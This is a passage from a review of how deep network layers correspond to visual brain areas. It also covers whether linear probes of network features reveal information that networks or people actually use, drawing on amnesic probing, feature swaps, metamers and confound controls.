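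These results show that a good model of V4 does not need more depth than a good model of V1. The brain may still use V1 to compute V4's responses, since a network can produce the same output through different computations. Even the best of these models explained only 37% to 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and the area, so modeling the rest might still require a hierarchy. The tests also did not cover areas beyond V4, whereas Zeman and colleagues and Storrs and colleagues found the clearest separation between V1 and areas well beyond V4.

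### One area at two depths

Most comparisons give each area a single response to each picture. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, followed the response over time. They recorded from electrodes in V1, V4 and IT of two macaques that viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories, and asked when activity in V4 helps to predict later activity in IT. Their model was

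$$\hat{Y}_t = W_r\, Y_{t-d} + W_i\, X_{t-d}$$

where $Y_t$ is activity in IT at time $t$, $X_{t-d}$ is activity in V4 at a time $d$ earlier, and $W_r$ and $W_i$ are fitted weights. IT's own past is in the model so that V4 gets credit only for what it adds.

V4 activity 46 milliseconds after the picture appeared helped to predict IT activity at 74 milliseconds, and V4 activity around 80 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at 120. The weights for the two V4 times differed, which suggests that IT draws on different information from V4 at each. Researchers often average over this whole period and treat it as a single forward pass.

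Anthes and colleagues then used RSA to compare the IT activity predicted from V4 with the layers of a ResNet-18. The earlier prediction matched early layers best, and the later one matched late layers best. This comparison covers only the part of IT's activity that a linear model can predict from V4, but they cite other work in which directly measured IT activity progressed the same way. They took their ResNet features from convolutions before the ReLU, so the block outputs could give somewhat different depths.

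Averaging over time also discards information about the picture. A linear classifier identified the category from IT's average activity 24.6% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A small recurrent network that received the activity as a sequence reached 42.5%, but only 30% when the researchers shuffled the order of the time steps during training. The same kind of network scored 25.4% on the averages, so its flexibility doesn't explain the gain.

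The early and late layers of a ResNet could therefore correspond partly to earlier and later moments in the same area. This fits Liao and Poggio's conjecture that visual cortex works like a ResNet with shared weights, in which each layer is a time step. Pham and colleagues describe related evidence from monkeys, in which shallow recurrent networks explained more of IT's activity than an eight-layer network without recurrence, and about as much as networks with more than 20 layers. But an ordinary ResNet-18 has different weights in every block, so matching its layers to two moments in IT does not show that IT repeats one operation.

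### Which part of the correspondence survives

The most consistent finding is a coarse order in which earlier layers best predict early visual areas and later layers best predict areas near the end of the ventral stream. This order appears with films and photographs, in plain and residual networks, and in ResNet-50s trained with and without labels. It isn't guaranteed, since Storrs and colleagues saw it only after fitting, and the evidence that V1 to V4 must follow such an order among themselves is weak.

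Matching a brain area to a stage number means little outside a particular network and readout. V1 to V3 can match stages 1 to 3 of a ResNet-50 or stages 3 and 4, depending only on how the network was trained. The layer that best matches V1 also comes later in deeper networks, at least in the comparison by Zeman and colleagues.

One-to-one matching between brain areas and layers has the least support. V1 recordings can drive late layers, scene areas match many depths at once, and the best layer for IT can change within 50 milliseconds. A finding that IT best fits stage 4 of a ResNet is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison area. If the same probes, fitted to the same people's responses to the same pictures, also matched V1 best to stage 4, the IT result would reveal little about what makes IT a late area.

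## From a readable feature to a claim about use

If a probe predicts beauty ratings well from the end of stage 4 of a ResNet-50, the features there contain information about beauty that a simple model can read. That result alone doesn't show that the network uses this information to recognise objects, or that people rely on similar information when they rate the pictures, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

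The last step of a ResNet-50 shows how a network can contain information without using it. The classifier computes 1,000 category scores, $s = Wh + c$, from 2,048 averaged features $h$. Because $W$ has only 1,000 rows, at least 1,048 independent directions $v$ in feature space satisfy $Wv = 0$. Moving $h$ along these directions leaves every category score unchanged, but a probe can still give these directions large weights.

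A network might have two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and compute its scores only from their sum. If people's ratings equal $h_1 - h_2$, a probe with weights of 1 and −1 predicts them perfectly, even though the difference has no effect on the network's answer. For a real ResNet, researchers could split the averages into a part that affects the scores and a part that doesn't, and fit a probe to each.

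To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads at an earlier depth, researchers have to change the features there, run the rest of the network and see whether its output changes. Checking the probe's prediction instead would only test the probe. An ImageNet network doesn't output beauty ratings, so this method can only show whether it uses the information to recognise objects.

### Removing a property from the features

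Amnesic probing removes a property from a network's features and measures how much worse the network then does its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed it for BERT, a language model that predicts words. They fit a linear classifier for the property, delete the directions it uses, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction $w$, the deletion is

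$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, this leaves $(0, 4)$.

In this test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and it got 94% of them right before any deletion. The last two columns of the table give its accuracy after deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
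|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected the starts of phrases far better than guessing, which would score 59%, yet deleting this information did no harm. Deleting grammatical relations did severe damage, but it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a control that deleted 738 random directions did nearly as much.

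Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT. With six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't be significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that readable information can go unused.

Deletion can exaggerate how much a network uses a property, because it also removes whatever correlates with that property. If most beautiful pictures are landscapes, deleting beauty from a ResNet's features would also delete much of the information about landscapes, and that loss alone might make the network recognise fewer categories. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the deleted labels back and retraining the later layers. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed something else.

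Deletion can also miss information that the network uses, because it removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may use the property in another form. For the same reason, Elazar and colleagues go too far when they say that a network cannot use information that a probe reads only at chance level. In the earlier example, a linear probe could not read edge strength until after the next ReLU. In a ResNet, researchers would also have to delete the information at the block output because of the skip connection.

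A probe may also find a direction that the network doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activity into many small features and compared those that matter to a true-or-false probe with those that matter to the model's answers. Removing features important to both changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

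*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of this problem to sampling noise, which gives even an unused direction a small correlation with the target. Probes without regularisation picked up such directions, while ridge probes mostly found directions that affected the network's output. This is encouraging for studies of human responses, which mostly use ridge regression. However, the study chose the ridge penalty that made interventions work best, and researchers who choose it by prediction accuracy may get less faithful directions.

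### Swapping features between pictures

Researchers can also copy features from a model's run on one picture into its run on another, which doesn't require finding a direction first. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes. They ran it on two pictures, one with an extra shape, copied the features at one position from one run into the other, and checked whether the count changed.

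In the middle layers, copying the features of a shape that was in both pictures from one picture to the other could change the model's count, although a linear probe predicted the count poorly from such positions. In the final layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate, but copying the features had no effect. A depth profile of probe accuracy at these positions would therefore peak in layers where the features no longer affected the model's count.

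This happens partly because the transformer takes its answer from a separate summary token. A ResNet averages all positions of its last map, so no position is left out in this way, though some directions in the features still can be.

Swaps can mislead too. Copying one position may have no effect because other positions hold the same information. When a swap changes the answer, that doesn't show what the copied features represent.

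Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a swap test on a ResNet-50. They fine-tuned the network on two sets of pictures, one of birds and one of cars, in which the background was a misleading clue to the category. They then made a second version of each picture with a different background. At each depth, they replaced the features at the background's positions with those from the second version and calculated

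$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the score of the originally predicted category, $z(x')$ is its score for the second version, and $z_l$ is its score after the swap at depth $l$. If the new background lowers the score from 8 to 5 and the swap lowers it to 5.3, $W_l$ is 0.9.

This value fell as the network got deeper and stayed low from a median of 61% of the way through for birds and 66% for cars. Counted in blocks, both points are around the middle of stage 3.

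The network can still be using the background when the value is low, because the background's influence has spread to other positions. One would expect this where receptive fields are about as wide as the image. Replacing the whole feature map would give a value of 1 at any depth, because all later features depend on it. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced region to allow for this spread, the drop came later but still occurred.

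The exact depth is uncertain, because two ways of choosing the new background gave estimates for the same picture that typically differed by 11% of the network's depth, or about two blocks. Wang and Lu also kept only pictures for which the background mattered, so their results describe how the background's influence spreads, not how often the network uses it. Still, the test gives direct evidence that the background affected the network's answer, which a probe that distinguished land from water could not have given.

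### Do people rely on the same information?

Even when a network uses some information, people may judge the same images by something else. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* examined this with 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity (how real they looked) and for quality. The researchers fitted a small nonlinear readout to each of six frozen networks to predict the authenticity ratings.

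The best networks reached correlations of 0.62 and 0.63, about 80% of the estimated ceiling. But the authenticity and quality ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity well just by detecting quality. The last column of the table gives the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity after removing from each what the quality ratings explain.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Correlation with authenticity after removing quality |
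|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (a ResNet trained without labels) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The VGG models were trained to predict authenticity ratings, but their predictions matched the quality ratings better. After controlling for quality, their predictions no longer correlated significantly with authenticity. EfficientNetB3 had the lowest correlation with authenticity of the six networks, and DenseNet161 had the highest. But EfficientNetB3 predicted more of the variation in authenticity that quality doesn't explain than DenseNet161 did.

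The quality ratings are noisy, so removing them doesn't remove quality completely. The quality that remains probably doesn't explain the other four networks' remaining correlations, because the VGG models tracked quality more closely than most and had almost no correlation left.

The study also mapped which parts of each image raised or lowered the predicted rating. One method, LIME, hides irregular patches and records how the prediction changes. Its maps were similar across repeated fits of the same network (average correlations from 0.76 to 0.88) but agreed only weakly between networks. Another method masks small squares instead, and its maps showed near-zero agreement between networks, except between the two VGG models (0.35).

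The LIME result is better evidence than the square-masking result. The study did not measure how well the square-masking maps agreed across repeated fits of one network, so that method may be noisy. Under LIME, repeated fits of one network agree closely partly because they use the same frozen features. But if networks with similar accuracy depend on different parts of an image, they can't all depend on the parts that people use.

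In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until a chosen network stage produced nearly the same features for it as for a photograph. In networks with skip connections, they matched features only where the paths rejoin, so that all later stages matched as well. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories.

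In ten networks, including ResNet-50, people recognised fewer of the images when the matched stage was later. For the last stages, people were close to guessing, although the networks still recognised the images. A probe at such a stage would give the noise-like image almost the same beauty rating as the original photograph, because their features are almost the same. People would presumably rate the two very differently.

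The mismatch seems to come largely from quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to late layers of several networks at once can look natural and recognisable. These images are also unlike the pictures in a study of beauty ratings, so people and a late stage could still depend on similar information for ordinary photographs.

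### Success that depends on the pictures

A probe can also succeed because some feature happens to correlate with the target in the pictures used to fit it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested for this in 25 transformers. The researchers fitted linear probes at every layer to classify each patch of a photograph as main object or background. They then tested the same probes on versions of the photographs with random textures and colours, and on abstract shapes.

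On ordinary photographs, accuracy rose over the first few layers and usually peaked around the middle, with the best networks reaching 98%. Early-layer probes did reasonably well on these photographs but fell to about chance on the controlled images, probably because they had learned features that often go with the main object in a photograph but do not define it. Middle-layer probes mostly kept working, and in several networks the random textures did not lower their accuracy.

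However, poor results on controlled images don't prove that the information is missing. New probes fitted to the abstract shapes detected cues such as symmetry on those shapes much better than the probes fitted to photographs had. The study didn't test ResNets or human responses, but a depth profile of a ResNet could have the same problem. If a rating is already predictable at stage 1, the probe should also be tested on pictures in which the obvious visual clues no longer correlate with the rating.

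In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (2026) tested whether features that resemble brain activity are a safer basis for claims about people, using the memorability of short videos. The model TRIBE v2 predicted the brain activity that each clip would cause, and a ridge regression predicted memorability from that activity. For comparison, Rodrigues fitted the same kind of regression to the visual features from which TRIBE v2 computes its predictions. The table gives rank correlations with memorability for 499 clips from Memento10k and 820 from VideoMem.

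| Fitted to | Tested on | Predicted brain activity | Visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

Before scoring the features, Rodrigues predicted that brain activity would do better on Memento10k by at least 0.02, but it did worse by 0.05. The reversal on VideoMem was therefore an unplanned finding, though the difference between the two collections was significant when tested directly.

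Without the visual features for comparison, the result of 0.544 could have been mistaken for evidence that brain-like features capture what makes a video memorable. Testing transfer only from Memento10k to VideoMem would have suggested that brain-like features generalise better than visual ones, but transfer in the other direction gave the opposite result. TRIBE v2 can also process sound and text, so the visual features are a complete control only where neither contributed to its predictions.

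A linear probe could also tell the two collections apart almost perfectly using either set of features. If researchers pooled the clips, a model could predict some of the differences in memorability just by detecting which collection each clip came from.

### Landscapes and pleasantness

Differences between picture categories can mislead a probe in the same way. Suppose half the photographs in a set are landscapes, with a mean pleasantness rating of 5, and the rest have a mean of 3. If ratings vary around each mean with a standard deviation of 1, the variance between the groups and the variance within them are both 1, so whether a picture is a landscape explains half of the total variance.

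Suppose the network's features hold no other information about pleasantness. If the best linear prediction of "landscape" at stage $k$ correlates with the true label at $r_k$, a pleasantness probe at that stage explains $r_k^2/2$ of the variance.

| Stage | Correlation with the landscape label | Variance in pleasantness explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 32% |
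| 4 | 0.95 | 45% |

The network only gets better at detecting landscapes, though the profile looks as if the network gradually builds a representation of pleasantness. Among landscapes alone, no stage would predict which ones people prefer.

Conwell and colleagues' beauty probes transferred from landscapes in one collection to landscapes in another. Category alone can't explain this, since both sets of images were landscapes.

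Whether the landscape feature is a shortcut also depends on why people like landscapes. The feature captures part of the reason if they find a picture pleasant because it shows a landscape, but it is only a stand-in if they like open space or daylight, which landscapes usually have.

The simplest check is to score the probe separately within landscapes and within the other pictures, and to compare its overall accuracy with that of a model that predicts each category's mean. A probe that only detects landscapes would score about zero within each group. One that distinguishes beaches from swamps could still score above zero within landscapes, so finer categories may need the same check.

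A stricter design reverses the link between category and rating. Researchers could fit the probe to pleasant landscapes and unpleasant interiors, then test it on unpleasant landscapes and pleasant interiors. A probe that detects landscapes would rank the test pictures in reverse, while one that detects pleasantness should still rank them correctly.

The most informative design changes only one detail in a picture. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make street scenes that differed in this way, for example in whether a pedestrian was present. They fitted probes to models that answer questions about images. Probes for the presence and number of pedestrians also worked on real photographs in most cases. Adding a probe's weights to a model's features could add a pedestrian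 to the model's description or remove one, so what the probes found affected the output. Yet for some details, the models answered wrongly even though a probe could read the right answer from their features.

*LINE* (2026) used an image editor to remove a single object from photographs and measured how the averages at the end of a ResNet-50 changed. A study of pleasantness could add litter to a landscape in the same way and ask new participants to rate both versions. If the edits changed people's ratings and the probe's predictions by similar amounts across many pictures, this would be evidence that both depend on the edited detail.

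Editing an image can leave traces of its own, so such a study would need a control like Wang and Lu's sham edit. They replaced a background with another of the same kind, such as one water scene with another. This changes the picture but keeps the clue.

### What a successful probe can rule out

A linear probe shows that information is available in a form that later layers could easily use. In a ResNet-50, each block begins with a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of channels. The next block can therefore read in one step anything that a linear probe can read from the channels at one position. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* makes a similar argument for transformers but acknowledges that its probes can't show how the networks use the information.

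Conwell and colleagues' probes of object-recognition features explained more than half of the variance in average beauty ratings of new photographs. This result rules out theories in which average ratings depend mainly on things those features cannot capture. People may use other information that correlates with the features, but a theory of beauty has to explain why the features predict the ratings so well.

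Controls let a probe rule out more explanations, as the comparison with untrained networks did for beauty ratings. In the figure-ground study, some probes worked just as well with random textures, so those networks don't separate objects from backgrounds by texture alone.

Researchers disagree about how much prediction reveals about the mind. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* describes one camp that treats prediction as a useful source of hypotheses and another that sees little reason to think networks represent images as people do, because networks fail many perceptual tests. The paper takes a position between the two, which its results support. The VGG models show that a network can predict a judgement from something that is only correlated with it, but the same analysis found four networks that also captured something specific to authenticity.
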